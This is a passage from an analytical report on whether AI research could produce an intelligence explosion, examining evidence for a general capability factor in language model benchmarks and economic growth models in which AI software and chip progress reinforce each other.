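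A better reply is that science could improve its instruments, libraries and computers but not the brains using them, and each new scientist had to learn the subject from the beginning. Chollet denies that brains were ever a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky finds that hard to believe. If AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, with the same computers, he would expect progress to be perhaps 50 times faster, and certainly not unchanged. The 50 is a guess, but he seems right that faster thinking would speed up progress.

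Chollet also argues that no individual could build an AI greater than itself, because civilisation as a whole does the building. In reply, Yudkowsky cites the game Garry Kasparov won against thousands of players who chose their moves together online. But a chess game offers one decision at a time, so extra players have little work to divide. AI research contains thousands of jobs that can be done at once, so a crowd is much more useful there.

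In the symposium, Hanson used the idea of a self-improving civilisation to argue that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce far greater intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores have risen by about three points per decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years. He thought such a population would be remarkable, but would not exceed us by as much as we exceed mice. He considered cultural development more powerful, but saw little reason to expect it to produce a gap that large within centuries either.

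The objection from science is the strongest of these objections to the feedback loop in machine design. AI research is a science, and its discoveries may get harder to make whether or not intelligence is a single quantity. The history of science is not conclusive here, because no earlier science improved its own researchers, but it is a reason not to assume that a feedback loop will accelerate.

### Prediction with nothing new to learn from

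The objection treats domains separately, while Benthall's argument concerns prediction, a task common to every domain. Benthall argues that a program that only rewrites itself, with fixed hardware and data, must eventually stop improving.

A program may start far below this limit. Suppose a program that uses Laplace's rule has seen 30 flips in the repeating pattern heads, tails, tails. It gives the next flip an 11 in 32 chance of being heads, or 34%. If the program is rewritten to check for patterns, it gives heads a probability close to 100%, with no new data and no faster machine. Further rewrites can't improve its predictions of this sequence, and no rewrite would improve its predictions of a fair coin. Rewriting the algorithm can therefore bring a large improvement, but it can't bring endless improvements from the same data.

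Benthall would call the pattern check a change to the program's prior, and so a change the program can't make intelligently. But a program that had met repeating sequences elsewhere would have an excellent reason to make it. Benthall doesn't call the argument decisive. He concludes that a self-improving system would mainly need better data and faster hardware, and that policy should attend to who has access to data.

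The argument applies to a loop in machine design as well as to general intelligence, but only if the designer is cut off from the world. AI companies don't cut their systems off, and every test of a new design produces new data, though it takes computing power and time.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models designers as agents that choose which hypothesis to test next. An agent's intelligence is represented by the probability that it picks the most useful hypothesis available. Otherwise, it picks at random. An agent with a probability of 0.9 finds useful hypotheses at most nine times as fast as one with 0.1, however many useless ones there are. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, the advantage is just under five. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always picked the most useful hypothesis needed 902 units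 of time when tests were slow, as in physical experiments, and 9.4 when each test was a hundred times faster.

The cap on the speed-up follows largely from Luuk's definition of intelligence as a probability, which can't exceed 1. The agents also never become more intelligent, and none can invent a quicker test. The minimum time set by testing is harder to avoid, because choosing well doesn't make a test run faster. Luuk accepts that this minimum is much lower in purely digital work. Much of AI design is digital, but its tests range from seconds for a small change to a program to months for training a large model.

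## Whether AI systems have a general factor of capability

Hanson's story about betterness sounds silly because nobody expects a person's jokes and investments to improve together. Researchers can give many AI systems many tests to check whether the systems' abilities improve together. Psychologists have tested people this way for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between human tests as 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means that one score determines the other.

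Spearman explained this by dividing every score into a general factor common to all the tests, a skill specific to each test, and noise. The general factor, which psychologists call *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance, or spread, in people's scores. If AI systems have such a factor, it is the best candidate so far for the single quantity in Bostrom's equation.

### Extracting a factor from three tests

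Ilić and Gignac collected the scores of 591 language models from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models. One of their twelve tests consists of school arithmetic problems in words. Another asks which of two words completes an ambiguous sentence, and a third asks about passages of European history. The models' scores on these three tests correlate as follows:

| | Arithmetic | Ambiguous sentences | European history |
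|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Ambiguous sentences | 0.69 | 1 | 0.86 |
| European history | 0.68 | 0.86 | 1 |

Suppose a single factor produces all three correlations. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its correlation with the factor. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for. For arithmetic, this is 0.69 × 0.68 ÷ 0.86, or 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.87 for ambiguous sentences and 0.85 for history. On average, the factor accounts for 76% of the variance, and the other 24% is specific skill or noise.

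Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their total variance as possible. Here the first component captures 83%. The figure is higher because the method sets aside no variance as noise, which Kearns (2026) points out, in the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, amounts to assuming that every benchmark measures without error. The 83% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the first component would capture a third of the variance even with three completely unrelated tests, and a tenth with ten.

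Three tests can't show that the single-factor explanation is right, since three correlations are just enough to work out three loadings. A fourth test adds three correlations but only one more loading, so the data can then contradict the explanation. When psychologists gave people larger sets of tests, the results did contradict it, because some scores remained correlated after allowing for *g*. Most psychologists now prefer a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom.

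### A common cause or many overlapping abilities

Very different mechanisms can produce the same correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) therefore separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, something in the mind that would cause it. Psychologists have proposed mental energy, processing speed and a particular network of brain regions as the cause. They can point out that sets of tests built independently to measure different abilities yield general factors that correlate above 0.95 with one another. The factor also predicts school results, job performance and health, and researchers have found evidence of a general factor in mice.

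The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that the correlations don't require a common cause. Suppose vocabulary, arithmetic and memory are independent abilities, so someone who is good at one is no more likely to be good at the others. Each of three tests draws equally on a different pair of these abilities. Any two tests share one of their two abilities, so their scores correlate at 0.5. The calculation above then finds a general factor that accounts for half the variance, although no ability contributes to all three tests.

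Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, ran a much larger version with 2,766 independent abilities, 11 tests and 1,000 simulated people. A single factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical test did not reject the single-factor explanation. That share was higher than usual; the average over a thousand repetitions was 29%. In another simulation, Shalizi generated random positive correlations among five imaginary tests without simulating any underlying abilities, and one factor still accounted for 47% of the variance on average. This follows largely from algebra, because whenever all the correlations are positive, there is a leading factor on which every test loads positively.

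The choice of tests can make the factor look stronger. In the first set of random correlations, the factor accounted for 56% of the variance. After Shalizi dropped the test that fitted the factor worst, it accounted for 68%. Psychologists do something similar when they reject a proposed intelligence test because it doesn't correlate well with the existing ones.

A factor can be a useful description without being a cause. When Shalizi analysed data on cars, the leading factor was roughly size. Bigger cars have higher prices, larger engines and more seats, and travel fewer miles per gallon. But an engineer can't make a car better at everything by raising its "size factor". Shalizi says factor analysis finds causes only in the way a stopped clock tells the time, by being right occasionally. His argument therefore removes the main evidence for a common cause but doesn't show that there isn't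 one. *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (Johnson 2014) treats this uncertainty as an example of a general problem in science, that the same evidence can fit more than one theory.

One rival theory, mutualism, matters particularly for the intelligence explosion because it involves feedback without a single underlying ability. It holds that abilities become correlated because they help one another develop, as when reading improves vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier.

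### Factor studies of language models

Burnell and Hao (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. They concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic", and that a change to a model might improve one capability and impair another. Most later work has found a single dominant factor. One example is *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

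| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and Hao | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | General factor with 66% of variance, plus a weaker one for knowledge and reading |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the *shared* variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor with 75% of variance |
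| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component with 90% of variance |

The pattern also appears outside English. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), one component explains 75% of the variance across eight tests in Danish.

These components are also useful for prediction. Kearns describes observational scaling laws, a method Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, which compresses a model's benchmark scores into a few components and uses them to predict how well the model will do at a new task. Kearns repeated the exercise 19 times, leaving out a different task each time, and the first component always explained at least 73% of the variance. One number can therefore predict a language model's score on an unfamiliar test quite well, whatever that number measures.

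The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable. Krakauer uses only five tests, so the first component would explain 20% of the variance even if the tests were unrelated. Kearns's 72% leaves out variance specific to a single task.

Most of the figures are higher than the 40 to 50% usual in people, but part of the difference comes from how the tests work. A language model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores contain less noise, and noise lowers correlations. When Ilić and Gignac checked this using only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63, still well above the human figure. They admit that their tests cover a narrower range than human ones, with nothing on spatial ability, and that this may have inflated the factor. They also dropped some questions whose answers didn't correlate positively with the rest of the test,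 which would tend to favour a general factor.

They had predicted four broad abilities under a general one, but that model failed, and a model with only a general factor fitted their data badly. Their final model needed the extra factor for knowledge and reading, and separate links between three pairs of similar tests. This structure resembles the hierarchy psychologists use to describe human abilities.

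Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as companies train models to reason at length and use tools. On a set of four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four later ones. The last figure is very weak evidence because the scores of four models can yield at most three components. Even with random scores, the first would explain at least a third of the variance, and usually a good deal more. Krakauer says the second factor that seems to appear in this period can't be confirmed with so few models.

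Krakauer also examines the correlations that remain after removing the general factor. Competition mathematics and PhD-level science are still positively correlated (0.59), as are school arithmetic and programming (0.53), but most of the other correlations turn negative. Krakauer interprets the negative ones as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. But because the five tests have almost equal loadings, removing the factor is close to subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then sum to roughly zero, which forces the correlations to average about −0.25. Krakauer's average is −0.24, so the negative correlations are in themselves almost no evidence of specialisation, though the two positive ones are more informative.

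### Why models might improve at everything together

Most of these studies compare old models with new ones, and that alone can create a general factor. Suppose that maths and law are separate skills, and that companies release four models a year. The average score in each subject is 20 in the first year, 50 in the second and 80 in the third. Each year, one model is 5 points above average in both subjects, one is 5 below in both, one is 5 above in maths and 5 below in law, and one is the reverse. Maths and law scores are then uncorrelated within each year, but they correlate at 0.96 across all twelve models.

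Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two in maths, and 0.68 for those of different types. Epoch warns that comparing a wide range of models can raise these figures. Some of the benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

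Krakauer measures how much of the correlation between tests depends on release date by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysing only the distances from the line. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in individual tests. The first component accounted for 77% of the remaining variance, compared with 90% before the adjustment. So models that scored above the trend for their release date on one test generally did so on the others.

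Model size is another possible explanation. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and a model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. This corresponds to about 29% of the variance in the factor. Kearns suspected that the dominant factor in such studies mostly reflects size, and tested this by holding the number of parameters constant. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation but not most of it.

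Kearns then built a model in which size affects the factors directly and capabilities affect scores through an S-shaped curve. In this model, the dominant factor was replaced by two large ones, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and a smaller one with 14%. Kearns presents this as removing a stand-in for size. However, a version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). In these data, whether one factor dominates seems to depend more on the scale of the scores than on whether the analysis accounts for size. The growth exponent depends on the choice of scale in much the same way.

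Neither Krakauer nor Kearns holds computing power constant. The computing power needed to train a model depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters, and newer models also benefit from better training methods. A convincing test would compare models trained with equal computing power at about the same time to see whether those better at maths are also better at law and programming.

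If computing power explained the factor, it would be a real common cause, but an odd one for Good's argument, because a machine doesn't get more chips just by being intelligent. The factor would rise when somebody bought chips or found a way to do more with the existing ones, and the feedback would then resemble Solomonoff's speed explosion or Ord's efficiency explosion.

Other explanations concern how companies train their models. They use much the same text from the internet, so a model that has learned more of it will do better on questions about law, history and chemistry alike. Companies also know which benchmarks customers look at, and try to improve on the previous year's scores on all of them. Human test scores have no equivalent influence on them.

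The result also depends on which models are included, and almost all the models in these studies are general-purpose language models. The protein predictor AlphaFold can't take a history test, so it isn't in the data. If researchers included Go programs, protein predictors and navigation systems, and gave them zeros for what they can't do, the general factor would be much weaker. The studies have therefore found a general factor among systems that companies designed to be general.

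### Epoch's index and its second dimension

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the common factor into a number for each model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing, where students may have sat different exams:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The statistical procedure estimates these values together from the scores, without using release dates or computing power. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

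A benchmark's slope determines how much a gain in capability raises a model's score. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a shallow slope, and a rise in capability from 140 to 150 takes a model from 39% to 59%. ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, and the same rise takes a model from 25% to 72%. The odds of success roughly double on WeirdML and increase about eightfold on ARC-AGI.

According to Epoch AI, a step from 100 to 110 on its index should in theory be as impressive as a step from 140 to 150, but individual scores have no meaning on their own. The index is therefore an interval scale, like Elo ratings in chess, but it lacks the corresponding ratio scale that Elo has, because the odds of success grow at a different rate on each benchmark as the score rises.

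Epoch AI reports that the highest index score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first models that reason at length appeared in September 2024. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, a steady gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon grows sevenfold every year.

A single number also hides differences between the leading models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in late 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on a maths-only index, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone choosing a model to do AI research might therefore reasonably prefer the one with the lower general score.

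The choice of benchmarks can also change the general ranking. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra four points ahead of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that the two perform about equally on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

These gaps are small compared with two years of progress. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Almost any weighting of the benchmarks would put the later model ahead over such a period, so the weighting matters mainly when models are released within a few months of each other.

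Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for what a single number leaves out, covering benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explains about half the variance, less than in most of the earlier studies, perhaps because the benchmarks are newer and more varied. Every benchmark in the published list has a positive weight on this component. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, gives positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to vision tests and the hardest maths. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

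Epoch AI compares two explanations of the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a company can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because customers want all of them and companies pay for the work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. The two explanations repeat the dispute between Spearman and Thomson, except that the second now includes company spending.

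Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and on models that carry out long tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence, and thinks the amount companies spend on specialised training data for particular industries is stronger evidence. There is also some evidence for the other side. When companies first trained language models to predict ordinary web text, the models overtook specialised programs at one language task after another without separate training for each.

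Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares several generations of models from one company, which removes some of the differences in data and methods. Relative to their general scores, most generations of Claude have been better at software engineering and worse at maths. The gap in maths may be closing, since the maths scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within a point of their general scores. A lasting profile like this is hard to explain if there is only one ability to raise. It doesn't show how strong a general factor would be among Claude models alone, and none of these studies estimates that.

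The separate indices also cannot show whether maths and software engineering have improved at the same rate, because, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the method rescales each of them to match the general index.

### Whether the factor could raise itself

Even if the deep explanation is correct and AI systems do have one underlying ability, it does not follow that the ability raises itself. People built the models in these studies, increasingly with the help of AI. The models' scores show that abilities have risen together from one generation to the next, but not that later models were better because earlier ones had more of the factor. An outside cause could also make abilities rise together, just as twenty plants grow together when a gardener waters them.

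In Chalmers's terms, the factor could serve as G, but strict tracking relates G to G′, the ability to create systems with more G. None of the benchmarks that Krakauer and Kearns analyse measures G′. WeirdML comes closer, because it requires models to write programs that learn from data. Its weight in Epoch AI's first component is 0.26, close to the highest weight of 0.30. So the general factor is associated with some skill at machine learning, at least on small problems. Designing a better successor also takes judgement about which large experiments are worth running, and a short test can't measure that well.

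People have a general factor of intelligence, *g*, which predicts how well they do at work, presumably including scientific work. But people with a high *g* have not used it to start a cycle in which each generation raises the *g* of the next. So even strong evidence for a general factor in AI systems would not show that this kind of feedback occurs.

A loop in machine design could also run in a contingent world, where skill at designing machines had no connection with law or diplomacy. In a deep world, a system that became better at AI research by raising the common ability would become better at everything else without separate work, whereas in a contingent world people or AI systems would have to work on every other ability separately. Epoch AI thinks that companies could keep doing this for as long as they have the money, data and computing power.

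*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the approach behind the index, suggests using the index to detect a sudden acceleration in capabilities, such as people expect from the automation of AI research. The index could show an acceleration, but not whether a feedback loop caused it. Scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length, and the obvious explanation for the difference is that people invented a new way of training and running models.

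Better evidence would come from an experiment in which AI systems design training methods. Several models with different scores on the index would each get the same chips and the same amount of time to find a way to train a small language model with less computing power. The experimenters would then measure how much computing power each method needs to bring the small model up to a fixed score. Computing power is measured on a ratio scale, so "twice as good" is meaningful here, unlike on the index. If the higher-scoring models find better methods, that links the factor to AI research. If a software engineering score predicts the results better than the general score, the useful capacity is narrower than the factor.

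Even a strong link could have a common cause, such as a company training its best model on AI research along with everything else. Researchers could check for this by raising a model's general score with training material unrelated to AI and repeating the test. They would also need models at many levels, because Chalmers's premise concerns the size of the gains. A steady advantage for better models wouldn't be enough if each further step up the index brought a smaller improvement in the method.

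## Feedback among several capacities, none of which amplifies itself

A capacity that can't raise itself can still be part of a feedback loop if it raises something else that raises it in return. Chalmers suggested that two capacities might amplify each other, but he didn't work out how strong the links would have to be. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works this out for technologies. Its model is an innovation network, in which progress in one field speeds up research in others.

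### Two technologies that speed each other up

Let S be the quality of AI software and H the quality of computer chips. Leaving out constants that only set the overall pace, the two-technology version of the model is:

rate of change of S = S^(1 − d) × H^a

rate of change of H = H^(1 − e) × S^b

The terms d and e measure diminishing returns, meaning how quickly discoveries in each field get harder as it advances. The terms a and b measure spillovers between the fields. Better chips help software research because the same money pays for more AI researchers, and better software helps chip research because the same chips can run more AI chip designers.

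Suppose that d and e are both 0.5. If chips never improved, software would have a growth exponent of 0.5, and each doubling would take about 1.4 times as long as the last. The same goes for chips if software never improved. Neither technology amplifies itself, but together they explode if

a × b > d × e

Suppose that chips improve by 5% a year and that both spillovers are 0.6. Software can then grow steadily at 6% a year, because at that rate the rising difficulty slows its progress by 3% a year (0.5 × 6%) and the better chips speed it up by 3% (0.6 × 5%). By the same reasoning, software growing at 6% supports chips growing at 7.2%. This is faster than the original 5%, so growth speeds up. With spillovers of 0.4, the same calculation gives chip growth of only 3.2%.

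| Both spillovers | a × b | d × e | 5% growth in chips comes back as | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 7.2% | faster than exponential |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5% | exponential |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 3.2% | slower than exponential |

The condition depends on the product of the spillovers, so a large one can make up for a small one. Spillovers of 0.9 and 0.3 have a product of 0.27, which is just enough to meet the condition. But if either spillover is zero, there is no loop, however large the other is.

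### A growth exponent that comes out of the loop

With more than two technologies, it's easier to put the effects in a grid, which mathematicians call a matrix. For spillovers of 0.6, it looks like this:

| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software progress | +0.5% | +0.6% |
| Pace of chip progress | +0.6% | +0.5% |

If software and chips both get 1% better, each of them then progresses 1.1% faster. That 1.1 is an eigenvalue of the matrix, which means that for some mix of improvements, here an equal one, the percentage rise in each capacity's rate of progress is 1.1 times the percentage improvement in that capacity. Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue is above 1. With spillovers of 0.4, the largest eigenvalue is 0.9. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to a network of five quantities: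 algorithms, data and three uses of computing power.

In the symmetric case, the pair behaves like a single quantity. If S and H start equal, they stay equal, and we can write A for both:

rate of change of A = A^0.5 × A^0.6 = A^1.1

This is the growth equation from the start of the report, with a growth exponent of 1.1. The two technologies' growth rates converge even if they start at different levels. So a scalar that raises itself follows from two quantities and the links between them, without anyone having to assume it.

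When the spillovers are unequal, no single growth exponent describes both capacities. With spillovers of 0.9 from chips to software and 0.3 from software to chips, software ends up growing 1.75 times as fast as chips. The growth exponent settles at about 1.014 for software and 1.025 for chips. Both capacities still go to infinity on the same date.

An exponent of 1.1 also produces a rather slow explosion. If the first doubling takes two years, ten doublings take 15 years, compared with 20 years for exponential growth and 28 for an exponent of 0.9. The supposed infinity comes 30 years after the start. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues warn in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of their paper, that a loop only just strong enough to explode may take many decades to do so.

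### Software, chips and the wider economy

The full model covers a whole economy. AI labour, defined here as software efficiency times the quality and number of chips, does some share of the tasks in software research, chip research, other research, and the production of goods and services.

Suppose that AI does 20% of the tasks in chip research, and that AI labour grows by 1%. The input to chip research then grows by 0.2%. If a doubling of cumulative chip research brings five doublings of chip quality, chips eventually get 1% better, which adds another 1% to AI labour. The original gain has reproduced itself through chip research alone. The condition for an explosion adds up the gains that come back through all four activities:

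(share of software research × software returns) + (share of chip research × chip returns) + (share of other research × its returns ÷ labour share) + share of production > 1

Each share is the fraction of tasks that AI does, except the labour share, which is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. The returns are the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The last two terms work through money, because higher output pays for more chips.

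Davidson and colleagues take the returns from historical data on research effort and progress. Software returns come out at about 1 and chip returns at about 5. The other two terms together add about 1.5 if AI does everything. This produces the following thresholds:

| Where AI does the tasks | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| All four activities | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 17% |
| Chip research alone | 20% |
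| Software research alone | 100%, which only just reaches the boundary |

At 17%, neither field of research could sustain an explosion alone, but the product rule shows that the two can together. Returns of 1 and 5 correspond to diminishing-returns terms of 1 and 0.2, if doubling the research input doubles the pace. Each technology's contribution to its own research offsets 0.17 of its field's term, leaving 0.83 and 0.03, with a product of 0.025. The spillovers between the fields are 0.17 each, and their product of 0.029 is slightly larger, so the two fields together narrowly sustain an explosion.

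These thresholds are surprisingly low, largely because of two assumptions. One is that unlimited AI labour on 13% of tasks can raise output without limit while people do the other 87% at their usual pace. Davidson and colleagues don't think this is realistic, but they find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

The other is the figure of 5 for chips, which comes from an industry with an exceptional record. If future chip research had returns of 2, the threshold would rise from 20% to 50% for chip research alone, from 17% to 33% for both kinds of research, and to about 22% for all four activities. Past progress in chips is good evidence that research there had unusually high returns, but weaker evidence of how long those returns will last.

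The model contains three feedback loops that could make AI labour more abundant:

- In the software loop, AI improves the programs that run on existing chips. It has the shortest rounds, but on these estimates it is exactly on the boundary even with full automation.
- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. It has the highest returns, but new designs have to go through manufacturing before they can help with the next round.
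- In the chip production loop, AI raises output, and some of the output pays for more chips. This needs no new ideas. If AI did every task in production, and technology stood still, output and the number of chips would grow exponentially, and any technological progress on top would push growth above that.

The loops reinforce one another, so the software loop doesn't have to be enough on its own. Full automation of software research brings the sum to 1, and automating 5% of the other activities adds about 0.3. In a simple simulation with these shares, Davidson and colleagues find that output goes to infinity within six years.

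The six-year figure should be treated with caution because the equations leave out the generation time that Ord stresses. In the equations, an improvement in S affects H immediately, but in practice a new chip has to be made in a factory, and a new factory takes years to build. Adding chips strengthens the loop but also adds slower steps, so it could be the loop most likely to accelerate without being the quickest to do so. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calibration partly because they expect them to be slower.

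### Where one capacity can't make up for another

In the network model, high chip returns compensate for mediocre software returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a model with fixed numbers of chips and people, in which two quantities can't compensate for each other. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much research a chip produces on those tasks.

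If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same AI labour is spread over more tasks. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both, so the outcome depends on the lower figure. Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. If efficiency returns were 0.9 instead, there would be no explosion, even though the product of the two figures would be 3.1.

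The estimates are uncertain enough that returns on either could be below 1. In Tadepalli's simulations, which draw the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, software alone produces an explosion 49% of the time. This roughly agrees with the network model, in which fully automated software research is on the boundary, although the two models use different methods.

Cunningham and colleagues give an example of how a link can weaken as the loop runs. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, both necessary, that each use half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. At first, a 1% improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once the process is 100 times as efficient, another 1% raises overall efficiency by only 0.01%. The total gain can never exceed a factor of two. Such a loop could accelerate for a while and then stall, which they call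 a growth spurt. The two-technology equations rule this out by assumption, because their spillovers are fixed.

### Which units the loop needs

A network doesn't require a conversion rate between software quality and chip quality, but it still requires a number for each. The choice of scale matters less than one might fear.

In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if each point raises research effort by more than about 15%, so that 4.5 points roughly double research effort. They roughly estimate that each point actually raises it by 9% at most, averaged over about a year, although they think this percentage has been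 increasing.

If Epoch AI had spaced the same models twice as far apart on its index, doubling efficiency would add nine points, each point would raise research effort by only about half as much, and the loop would be just as strong. Stretching the index unevenly would make no difference either, because any change in the measured effect of efficiency on capability would be cancelled by an opposite change in the effect of capability on research effort. So it isn't a problem here that capability has no natural unit. The strength of the loop depends on how much an improvement in algorithms speeds up the search for further improvements, and algorithmic efficiency is on a ratio scale because it is defined by the computing power needed to reach a given result.

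The choice of scale matters a little more for the quantities that accumulate. If we measure chips by the square of their quality in the symmetric pair with spillovers of 0.6, the diminishing-returns term for chips falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the spillover from chips to software falls from 0.6 to 0.3. This halves both the product of the spillovers, to 0.18, and the product of the diminishing-returns terms, to 0.125, so the test gives the same result. Tadepalli also notes that the level of technology has no natural units, and works with ratios that don't depend on them. The scales can't be entirely arbitrary, because taking a logarithm would change the form of the equations, but the test for an explosion depends less on the choice of scale than the growth exponent does.

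### From technologies to mental skills

The equations describe two technologies, S and H, not minds. Anyone who uses the model to argue that several cognitive capacities could explode together is interpreting it, and has to supply new numbers for those capacities.

Take coding and scientific judgement, meaning the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Suppose progress in each gets harder at the same rate as before, with diminishing-returns terms of 0.5. If the cross-effects are equal, both have to be above 0.5. Doubling an AI's judgement would have to make its coding improve more than 41% faster, and doubling its coding skill would have to do the same for its judgement. If the effect of coding on judgement were only 0.2, a 15% speed-up, the effect of judgement on coding would have to exceed 1.25. Doubling judgement would have to make coding progress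 about 2.4 times as fast.

Experiments on training give some idea of how skills affect one another, though they measure something different. In reinforcement learning, a model tries problems and training rewards it for correct answers. Researchers can train a model this way in one field and test it in another:

- *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training a small language model on science raised its score on a hard science test by about 27 percentage points, while training on mathematics raised it by about nine.
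- *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse. Training on code helped a model already tuned to follow instructions on most other tasks, but the effects on an untuned model were quite different.
- *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, coding and science gained considerably from training in other fields. Logic, simulation and tables gained little, and so did the harder tests in mathematics and coding.

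These effects are uneven and some are negative, so the entries in a matrix of mental skills may not all be positive. But the untuned model did worse partly because training on code had made its output format so rigid that the scoring program couldn't always find the answer.

More importantly, the spillovers in the equations are effects on the pace of further progress, so a gain of nine points on a science test doesn't count as one. A better coder could speed up progress in judgement by building the tools and running the experiments that show how to train it, even if practice at coding did nothing for the coder's own judgement. Training one skill could also improve another without speeding up later progress in either.

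The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model of AI progress, separates coding from "research taste", which is close to what I have called scientific judgement. In the model, better coding lets a company run experiments faster, but the company soon runs short of computing power for them, so further gains in coding matter less and less. The effect of coding on judgement therefore shrinks, and so does the product of the cross-effects.

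The same model can still produce an explosion, usually through taste. In its fastest scenarios, better taste gets more out of each experiment, which improves taste fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". Because one skill amplifies itself, this is closer to Chalmers's original argument than to a network of capacities.

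The two skills also have a common driver in the model, since both improve with effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Tadepalli's capability and efficiency likewise both depend on one level of technology. A model can therefore distinguish several skills and still have a single quantity driving the feedback loop. In these two models, that quantity measures the state of AI technology and is not claimed to measure intelligence.

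## Restating the argument in terms of automated AI research

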